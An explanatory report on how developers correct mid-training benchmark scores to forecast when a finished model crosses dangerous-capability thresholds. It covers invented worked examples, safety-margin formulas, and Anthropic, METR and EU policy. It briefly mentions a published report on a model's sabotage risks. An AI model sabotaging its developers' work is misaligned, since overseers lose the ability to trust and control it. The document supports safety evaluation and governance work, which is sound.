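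Agent transcripts may not explain the whole jump, because stage 3 also quadrupled the length of the training texts. The stage 2 model could process long runs only with a method that extends a model beyond the text lengths it was trained on, so some of its failures may have come from handling long transcripts poorly.

Either way, a correction fitted at stage 2 would probably be wrong at stage 3. Suppose post-training would take the stage 2 checkpoint to 60% and the stage 3 checkpoint to only 62%, because post-training teaches most of what the transcripts teach. These two scores are invented, since Qin and colleagues give no finished scores for this model. Applying the stage 2 gap at stage 3 would predict 77% if the gap is treated as constant in points, and 83% if it is treated as constant in log-odds. Both predictions are too high because training on the transcripts has already closed part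 of the gap, and the old correction adds that part again. In the same study, light fine-tuning added much less to the base models that already did well in the adapted scaffold, which is consistent with this explanation.

New data can also make the old correction too small. Qi, Nie and colleagues (*EvoLM*, 2025) trained more than 100 small models from scratch to compare choices at each training stage. As they continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical text, its average on general base-model tests slowly fell. But after identical SFT, the version with 50 billion tokens of mathematics scored 19.3% on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, compared with 6.0% for the version without any. A correction based on the general average would have predicted a decline. The gain from RL also tended to grow with the amount of mathematical text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training,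 and RL on Reasoning Language Models* reports a similar result for 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems. With total compute held fixed, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

New training data can shrink the gap if the model learns something from them that post-training would have taught anyway, or widen it if they prepare the model to learn more from post-training. The two effects can roughly cancel, which may be why the gap in log-odds stayed constant through mid-training in MobileLLM-R2. A developer cannot know in advance which effect will be larger.

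The usual sign of a data change is that one kind of score moves and the others do not. Over the last third of stage 3, pass@1 on software repair rose by 4.35 points while Qin and colleagues' average on ordinary benchmarks rose by 0.09. Over the last third of stage 2, when the data included questions and instructions, the ordinary average rose by 2.31 points and software repair by 0.73. A predictor that estimates agent scores from ordinary benchmarks would have wrongly predicted more progress in stage 2 than in stage 3. Someone judging another developer's estimate should therefore ask for the date of every data change and check that the calibration branches were taken both before and after each one.

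### Training on the test task

Pretraining data can raise a base score without containing any test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call any use of knowledge about a test during training "training on the test task". Developers do this openly when they add instruction data or question-and-answer templates to pretraining. They may also do it indirectly, by choosing the data mix that gives the best benchmark results in small trials. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more deliberate version, which ranks a sample of 10 million web documents by similarity to benchmark examples and trains a classifier to rank the rest.

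Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores leave the floor, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices, and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

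They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on both tests, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some that had scored at chance improved by more than 10 points.

A second experiment makes it more likely that familiarity with the task caused the lead. Using only older models, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of each on the task data. The tuned copies led the untouched ones by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as newer models had led older ones. Fine-tuning both groups further removed the difference again.

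Correcting a checkpoint's score can also count the same gain twice. If question-and-answer data raise the GSM8K score by 19 points halfway through a run, a forecast that still adds the old gap rises by 19 points, although the finished model's score may hardly change.

The remedy is to give every checkpoint the same task-specific fine-tuning before scoring it, and to use the tuned score as *b*. Fine-tuning for three passes over the mathematics data takes about 600 million tokens, or 0.03% of a 2-trillion-token run. The analyst must refit the correction to the tuned scores, because fine-tuning leaves a smaller gap to correct. The fine-tuning has to be long enough for a checkpoint unfamiliar with the task to catch up with a familiar one, or part of the distortion will remain.

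A model's score can depend heavily on the data used to fine-tune it. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a method that needs no training set. The model first learns the format through RL on one labelled question, then practises on the test questions without seeing their answers, with a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the labelled question moved the score by less than a point. Practising on the test questions seems not to inflate scores much, since models that practised on half of MATH-500 scored almost the same on the other half.

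With this method, the average 27-point lead of tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over their base model nearly vanished. The comparison used published scores, so part of that lead was probably the low-baseline error that Chandak and colleagues found in RL papers. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept an advantage even with this method. Equal practice therefore removes the part of a gap that comes from familiarity, but not the part that comes from a stronger teacher.

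An analyst can check whether a checkpoint has become familiar with a test's format, without training it further, by asking the same questions in a different format. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead over older ones under full-answer scoring, but they had a large lead when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions with lettered options. If a checkpoint's score jumps on the lettered version while its full-answer score stays flat, it has probably learned the format and little else.

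### Learning-rate decay and very long pretraining

More pretraining usually improves the base score, but it can lower the post-trained score. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout its 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the one at 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. No correction that rises with *b* can fit this part of a run, because *p* falls while *b* rises.

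Springer and colleagues' explanation is that a longer-trained model is more sensitive to any change in its weights. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of very small models, and the damage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it destroys more of what a longer-trained model has learned. Past some point, that loss exceeds the gain from extra pretraining.

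This may not happen in a large run. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had lower learning rates as well as more tokens. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that the falling rate is the main cause. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stays constant until a late decay phase, sensitivity to noise was flat until the decay began and then rose sharply. The ability lost in fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin et al. acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

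Token count may also matter on its own. Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters, each ending at a learning rate of zero, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. Qi and colleagues also completed the learning-rate schedule for every model, and they saw some scores outside mathematics fall after SFT or RL once a 1-billion-parameter model had passed 160 billion tokens.

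*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why developers will keep training for longer anyway. The paper compared models under 1 billion parameters, with equal compute for pretraining and equal compute for inference. Small models trained well past the customary 20 tokens per parameter beat larger ones trained near that ratio, because the same inference compute produced many more samples from the small models. The advantage remained after fine-tuning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, an 84-million-parameter model solved 66.8% and the best conventionally trained model solved 57.6%. This is compatible with the findings of Springer and colleagues, who compared one model with itself at different points in pretraining. A developer might therefore accept some loss in fine-tuning to get a model that takes less compute to run.

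The effect of learning-rate decay on the finished score is less settled. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without decay. Its 8-billion-parameter model without decay scored 0.8 points below the best decayed one before SFT and 1.1 points above it after SFT, though the tests used before and after were different. Qi and colleagues found the reverse when they compared a complete run of 40 billion tokens with a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens from a run of 160 billion, before its learning rate had decayed.

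| 1-billion-parameter model | Base average | MATH level 1 after SFT, pass@16 | MATH level 2 after SFT, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run, 40 billion tokens | 49.38% | 17.96% | 14.88% |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion tokens | 49.06% | 9.38% | 8.72% |

The base scores differ by a third of a point, but after SFT the complete run solved nearly twice as many of the easiest problems. Yano and colleagues searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model, while Qi and colleagues gave each model one pass over the same 100,000 examples. This difference in method may explain some of the disagreement. The two studies also used different models and amounts of pretraining.

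If the final run will end with a decay phase, each calibration branch should have one too, as in Shen and colleagues' experiments, and so should the checkpoint whose finished score the analyst wants to predict. Mixing decayed and undecayed checkpoints can give two values of *p* for practically the same *b*. The developer can also monitor growing sensitivity with little compute by adding the same small amount of noise to each checkpoint and recording how much its bits per byte worsens. If the noise worsens later checkpoints more, the developer has reason to post-train a new branch before trusting the old curve.

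### A final recipe unlike the calibration recipe

The calibration recipe is short because the developer has to run it many times, while the final recipe is usually longer and newer. The error from this mismatch does not show up in the base scores, because the checkpoint is the same whichever recipe follows it.

The balance between SFT and RL affects which test scores improve. Qi and colleagues divided 100,000 examples between the two methods in different proportions. Mathematics scores, which the training targeted, rose with the share given to SFT until that share reached about 70%, then levelled off. Scores on other kinds of reasoning were highest when 90% of the examples went to RL. Many passes of SFT also left less room for RL to improve scores. A developer who calibrates the correction with SFT alone and then releases a model trained with heavy RL could therefore underestimate its scores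 on some tests and be roughly right on others.

More RL does not always raise scores either. In the same experiments, RL gains flattened around 150,000 to 200,000 examples. Performance dropped drastically at 350,000 and 400,000, when the models' answers grew so long that they often exceeded the token limit. An analyst who extended the earlier trend would have overestimated these later scores.

The token limit during RL can reverse the sign of the correction. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained models with RL under fixed token limits and tested them on 60 competition problems under a range of limits. In all 18 runs, the trained model beat its starting model at low limits and lost to it at high ones. If a developer calibrates with short answers to save money, the measured gain may not apply to a finished system that can reason for much longer.

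A recipe can also become outdated without anyone changing it. In the arithmetic experiments with 100-million-parameter models, pretraining covered problems of 2 to 10 operations. RL improved pass@1 on those problems but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, provided the RL problems were slightly beyond what pretraining had covered. As a checkpoint improves, a fixed set of RL problems goes from slightly too hard to too easy. Later branches may then show a shrinking gap even though a new set of problems would still produce a large gain. Before each calibration, the developer should check that the checkpoint fails many of the RL problems on a single attempt but solves them in some repeated attempts.

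As post-training recipes improve, they add to the correction's error. On the ten-hour post-training test, a correction fitted to the best recipe of March 2026 would have been about 16 points too low by November. That test rewards tuning for particular benchmarks, so it is at best a rough guide to how fast a large developer's own recipe improves.

Changes in RL compute are easier to correct for, because the developer can continue RL on one branch well past the calibration budget and measure how much each tenfold increase in compute adds. That branch should be taken late in pretraining, because the gain from each tenfold increase grew with pretraining in the chess experiments.

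### When to refit

The most direct check is to post-train one branch from just before a change and one from just after it, using the same recipe, and compare the gaps. A small difference is weak evidence, because with 500 tasks, base scores near 30% and finished scores near 60%, chance alone can make the two gaps differ by about 0.37 in log-odds, or roughly 9 points of finished score. Running each task several times reduces this error. If the gaps still differ, the analyst should drop the older branches from the fit, or at least reset the curve's level to match the newer branch.

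A developer should refit the correction, or show with such a pair of branches that it still holds, after any of these events:

1. The pretraining mix gains a new kind of data, such as instructions, worked solutions or agent transcripts, or the developer starts selecting data by benchmark results.
2. The maximum length of training texts increases.
3. The learning rate begins to decay, or the developer changes the schedule or extends the run beyond its planned length.
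4. Finished scores on new branches stall or fall while base scores keep rising, or the same amount of noise does more damage to the weights than before.
5. One score jumps between neighbouring checkpoints while related scores stay flat, or letter scoring improves without full-answer scoring.
6. The planned post-training changes in its data, its teacher model, its balance of SFT and RL, or its amount of RL.
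7. The RL problems have become too easy for the current checkpoint.
8. The token limit, number of attempts, scaffold, prompt format, parser or benchmark version changes for either the base or the finished score.
9. The base score moves outside the range of the branches in the fit.
10. A newly post-trained branch misses its prediction by more than the error measured on earlier held-out branches.

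## Setting a safety margin around a corrected score

A corrected score is a best estimate, so even if the method is sound, the finished model will score higher about half the time. That does little harm when a developer is choosing between checkpoints, but when the score is compared with a danger threshold, underestimating the model is worse than overestimating it. A developer that prepares for a capability its model never reaches loses time and money, while one that misses the capability may train, use or store a dangerous model without adequate protection.

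Let F be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a missed crossing. The developer should act when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds F/(F + M). If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, that probability is 5%. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance that the true score is above its upper end, so the developer should act once the upper end reaches the threshold, even if the best estimate is well below it.

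### A run that seems to stay below its threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer plans to train a model on 12 trillion tokens and has set a threshold of 50% on a 500-task test of autonomous hacking. It has branched the run four times and given every branch the same post-training. It then fits a straight line in log-odds against the logarithm of T, the number of tokens in trillions:

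ln(p/(1 − p)) = −1.714 + 0.654 × ln T

| Tokens, trillions | Post-trained score | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 22.1% |
| 4 | 31% | 30.9% |
| 6 | 37% | 36.8% |
| 8 | 41% | 41.3% |
| 12 | not yet trained | 47.8% |

The line is within 0.3 points of every score. A line fitted to only the first three branches predicts 41.6% for the fourth, so the method also passes a test on later data. The usual formula for a 95% prediction interval, which uses how far the line misses each score, gives 46.0% to 49.7% at 12 trillion tokens. The developer might conclude that the finished model will stay just below the threshold.

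But the final post-training may be better than the short recipe used on the branches. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, three public releases beat versions fine-tuned with a common recipe by 0.30 to 0.46 in log-odds, with a median of 0.35. A gain of 0.35 would raise the finished model in this example to about 57%, and a quarter of that gain would be enough to reach 50%.

The better recipe has the same effect as training on 1.7 times as many tokens, so it moves the crossing from 13.7 trillion tokens, after the end of the run, to 8.0 trillion. The newest checkpoint may therefore already be at the threshold, although its branch scored only 41%. This possibility can't be detected from the good fit, because all four branches used the same recipe.

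### Three errors in the estimate

*Sampling noise* is the error from testing on a limited number of tasks. With one attempt at each of 500 tasks, each branch score has a standard error of about 2 points, or 0.1 in log-odds. If these errors are independent, the forecast has a standard error of 0.10, and its 95% range is 43% to 53%. That is much wider than the interval from the formula, which estimated the noise from the scores' small distances from the line. Four scores can fall close to a line by luck. The branches are also tested on the same tasks, so if those tasks are harder than average, the whole line will be too low even if every score falls on it.

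*Fit error* comes from using the wrong curve or extending it too far. Fitting log-odds as a straight line in the number of tokens, rather than in its logarithm, predicts 57% at 12 trillion tokens with no change of recipe. This line misses the four scores by 1.4 to 1.9 points, each within one standard error. The gains between branches shrink from 9 points to 6 to 4, which favours the logarithm, but 500 tasks are too few to rule out the other line. A change in the data or learning rate after the last branch would add to this error. Extrapolating would also add to it, as in the chess experiments, where the errors were largest for models bigger than any in the fit.

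*Recipe and scaffold uncertainty* comes from differences between the system the developer calibrated on and the one that someone eventually builds. These differences mostly raise the score, because developers keep the changes that help and attackers can choose the best version available. The analyst should therefore raise the centre of the range as well as widen it. A better scaffold and more compute could add to the gain from the recipe. METR gained 0.36 in log-odds this way for GPT-4, and adding that to the example would take it to 65%.

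If the errors are independent and roughly normal in log-odds, the upper end of a 90% range is

U = ŷ + δ + 1.645 × √(σₙ² + σ_f² + σᵣ²)

Here ŷ is the forecast from the line, δ is the expected gain from the final recipe and scaffold, and σₙ, σ_f and σᵣ are the standard errors from noise, the fit and the recipe. Suppose δ is 0.35, σₙ is 0.10, σ_f is 0.10 and σᵣ is 0.15. The range is then 48% to 65%, and the finished model has about a 90% chance of exceeding 50%. If δ and σᵣ were both zero, the chance would still be about 27%, well above the 5% at which this developer should act.

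The formula also shows that measuring how much the final recipe adds would help most. If the measurement showed that it adds nothing, with a remaining error of 0.05, the upper end would fall from 65% to 54%. Using four times as many tasks would halve the sampling noise but lower the upper end by less than a percentage point.

The safety margin in this example is δ plus the error term, or 0.69 in log-odds. Subtracting it from the 50% threshold gives an *action level* of 33%. The developer should act as soon as a forecast made with the calibration recipe reaches that level.

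### What Anthropic has required of itself

Anthropic has handled the gap in several ways since 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, called for a full assessment of a model after either a fourfold increase in *effective compute* or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Effective compute expresses a pretrained model's improvement on relevant tasks as the increase in training compute that would produce it. Anthropic used calendar time for fine-tuning and other elicitation methods because it had no metric for their effect.

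The assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Testers had to use versions without safety training, because someone might steal the weights or bypass the safeguards. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, further fine-tuning and expert prompting. A base checkpoint would therefore get some post-training before being tested, which removes part of the gap.

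The policy called for only informal forecasts of later improvement. It included headroom for someone modifying or stealing the model in the months after testing, but Anthropic called these effects very difficult to estimate. Anthropic's only figure for post-training was an "informal estimate" that enhancements were equivalent to a threefold increase in effective compute per year. It used the figure to describe the overall pace of AI progress and did not apply it to checkpoints.

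That figure allows a rough check on the two triggers. Threefold per year is about 1.7-fold in six months. If pretraining had grown almost fourfold in that time, the combined improvement between full assessments could have approached sevenfold. In the invented run, if effective compute rises in proportion to tokens, a developer that assessed the model at 4 trillion tokens would not reach the compute trigger until 16 trillion. The run would end before then, so only the six-month rule could require another assessment.

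The first version of the policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer and set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. Anthropic dropped both in 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right buffer. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

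The 2026 versions work differently. Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (3.4, July 2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months arguing the case for its models. It also publishes an analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The current version has no compute trigger, numerical buffer or minimum standard of elicitation. The reports cover models that Anthropic has released or deployed internally, so an unused checkpoint would not normally need one.

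This gives Anthropic more freedom to choose suitable evidence but gives outsiders less to check. Under the 2024 policy, they could at least ask whether effective compute had grown fourfold. Now they have to judge whether the argument in a Risk Report makes enough allowance for gains from later post-training.

### METR's advice and the European code

METR says its GPT-4 study "could inform" the safety margin for further post-training enhancements. The appropriate margin depends on which model was tested, because one for GPT-4's base model would have to cover the whole gain from post-training, while one for the released model would have to cover only later improvements.

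METR (2024) also presents an example evaluation protocol meant to avoid being overly conservative. Its later example framework, which it does not offer as its own recommendation, sets margins according to the level of uncertainty. In one of the framework's cyber tiers, a model reaches the threshold when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours (METR). A developer could compare a forecast like the one in the invented run directly with such a threshold. The framework also includes a light test at every doubling of effective compute, which would bring the next test in that run forward from 16 trillion tokens to 8 trillion.

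The European rules are more specific about what a margin should cover. The final text of the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They then have to add a safety margin that takes into account:

- capability improvements after the assessment
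- under-elicitation in the tests
- the "historical accuracy of similar assessments"
- the chance that someone gets around the safeguards.

These provisions cover most of the errors in a corrected score. Later capability improvements and under-elicitation correspond to recipe and scaffold uncertainty, and a developer can measure historical accuracy by comparing earlier forecasts with the finished scores. But the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. Signatories must describe their margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for proceeding would no longer hold. For a corrected score, those conditions would include a new post-training recipe or a change in the pretraining data.

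For full evaluations, Samwald and colleagues require signatories to match the elicitation that relevant attackers could achieve and the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are likely to have. The lighter tests during training don't have to meet this standard, but if the results are worrying, signatories must broaden the assessment or run a full one. Signatories choose what triggers the lighter tests, and can also base the triggers on inference compute or new access to tools.

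The code also requires a developer to take measures before continuing development if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. In the invented run, the developer would therefore have to take measures at 8 trillion tokens if it had a credible forecast of 57% at 12 trillion and passing 50% would make the risk unacceptable without new safeguards.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its signatories. Reported practice varied widely that year. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and found that only those three described elicitation methods in their reports. OpenAI's cyber evaluations used 12 attempts per task, while Google DeepMind's used 10 to 50. Scores from such different numbers of attempts need different corrections, even if the models are equally capable.

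None of these documents contains a rule for converting a base checkpoint's score into the finished model's score. Anthropic's threefold figure was an informal estimate, and the company abandoned its sixfold buffer partly because it could not support a precise number. The gains METR measured are the best supported, but they come from particular enhancements to GPT-4. A developer therefore has to justify its margin with results from its own run.

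### When the range includes the threshold

In the invented run, the range of 48% to 65% includes the 50% threshold. The developer can try harder to elicit the capability, post-train a copy of the checkpoint, or act as if the model had reached the threshold.

More elicitation can confirm a danger but is much weaker at ruling one out. The capability is present if a better scaffold takes the 8-trillion-token branch above 50%, but if several attempts fail, the team may not have found the right method. Elicitation also takes time. The European code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and a training run can progress a lot in a month. Anthropic found that assessing its models every three months left its teams too little time for thorough testing, and extended the interval to six.

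Post-training a copy is the most informative test, because the final recipe is the largest source of uncertainty. The developer would branch the run at 8 trillion tokens and apply the planned recipe and scaffold. A score near 50% would confirm a gain of about 0.35, while a score near 41% would suggest the new recipe adds little. With 500 tasks and one attempt at each, the difference between the old and new scores has a standard error of up to 0.13. A measured gain of 0.35 could therefore reflect a true gain from about 0.1 to 0.6, so the developer should use more tasks and run each several times.

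This test can itself create a dangerous model, because the copy will reach the threshold if the planned recipe is as good as the developer fears. The team should secure the copy's weights and restrict access to it before training begins.

Acting as if the model had reached the threshold gives protection without waiting for better evidence. Anthropic's 2024 policy made this the default. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to adopt the stronger safeguards and check that the model did not need the next level as well. Anthropic accepted that the stronger safeguards might apply for a substantial period to models that had not been shown to be close to the threshold. If a model was just below the threshold, the company could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

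Anthropic took a similar approach in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic). It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risks, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

Most developers would do best to combine these responses. Safeguards against theft can take longer to build than a branch takes to train, so developers should start building them as soon as the upper end of the range reaches the threshold. They can then post-train the copy under those protections and concentrate the elicitation effort on it. If the resulting range still includes the threshold, they should keep the stronger safeguards for the rest of the run.

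### The cost of a generous margin

A generous margin is justified when the consequences of underestimating a model's capabilities would be hard to reverse. Nobody can recall stolen weights, for example, and whoever holds them can keep applying better post-training for years. A mid-run estimate is also more likely to be too low than too high, because it usually relies on a shorter post-training recipe and an older scaffold than the finished system will have.

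The objection to generous margins is that they cause burdensome false alarms. Suppose the developer in the example applies its 33% action level to each checkpoint. The model reaches that level just before 5 trillion tokens. If the final recipe adds 0.35, the developer has about 3 trillion tokens of training to prepare before the model actually crosses the threshold at 8 trillion. If the recipe adds nothing, the finished model scores 48%, and the developer has kept the extra safeguards for more than half the run without needing them.

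Frequent false alarms can also weaken the policy, because staff may stop taking them seriously and managers may relax the rule. Competition adds to the pressure to relax it. Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a serious argument against automatic pauses based on an uncertain forecast, but a much weaker one against securing weights or testing a branch, since neither has to stop the training run.

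A developer can make false alarms less disruptive by matching its response to the probability of crossing the threshold. In the example, a 5% chance could trigger better security and a test of the final recipe. The developer could reserve a pause or limits on internal use for cases where the best estimate is above the threshold or a branch actually crosses it.

The developer should choose these levels before it sees the scores. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that setting risk criteria in advance prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance shortly before a deployment decision. The same reasoning applies to the margin, because a developer that can choose δ after seeing a forecast of 48% has an incentive to choose zero.

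The margin can still change between runs as evidence accumulates. For each forecast, the developer should record the expected score, the range, the assumed recipe gain and the score the finished system reached. If forecasts that assumed no recipe gain were too low by an average of 0.2 in log-odds, 0.2 is a better starting value for δ than a figure from another company's models. The spread of the errors around that average gives a measured value for the error term.
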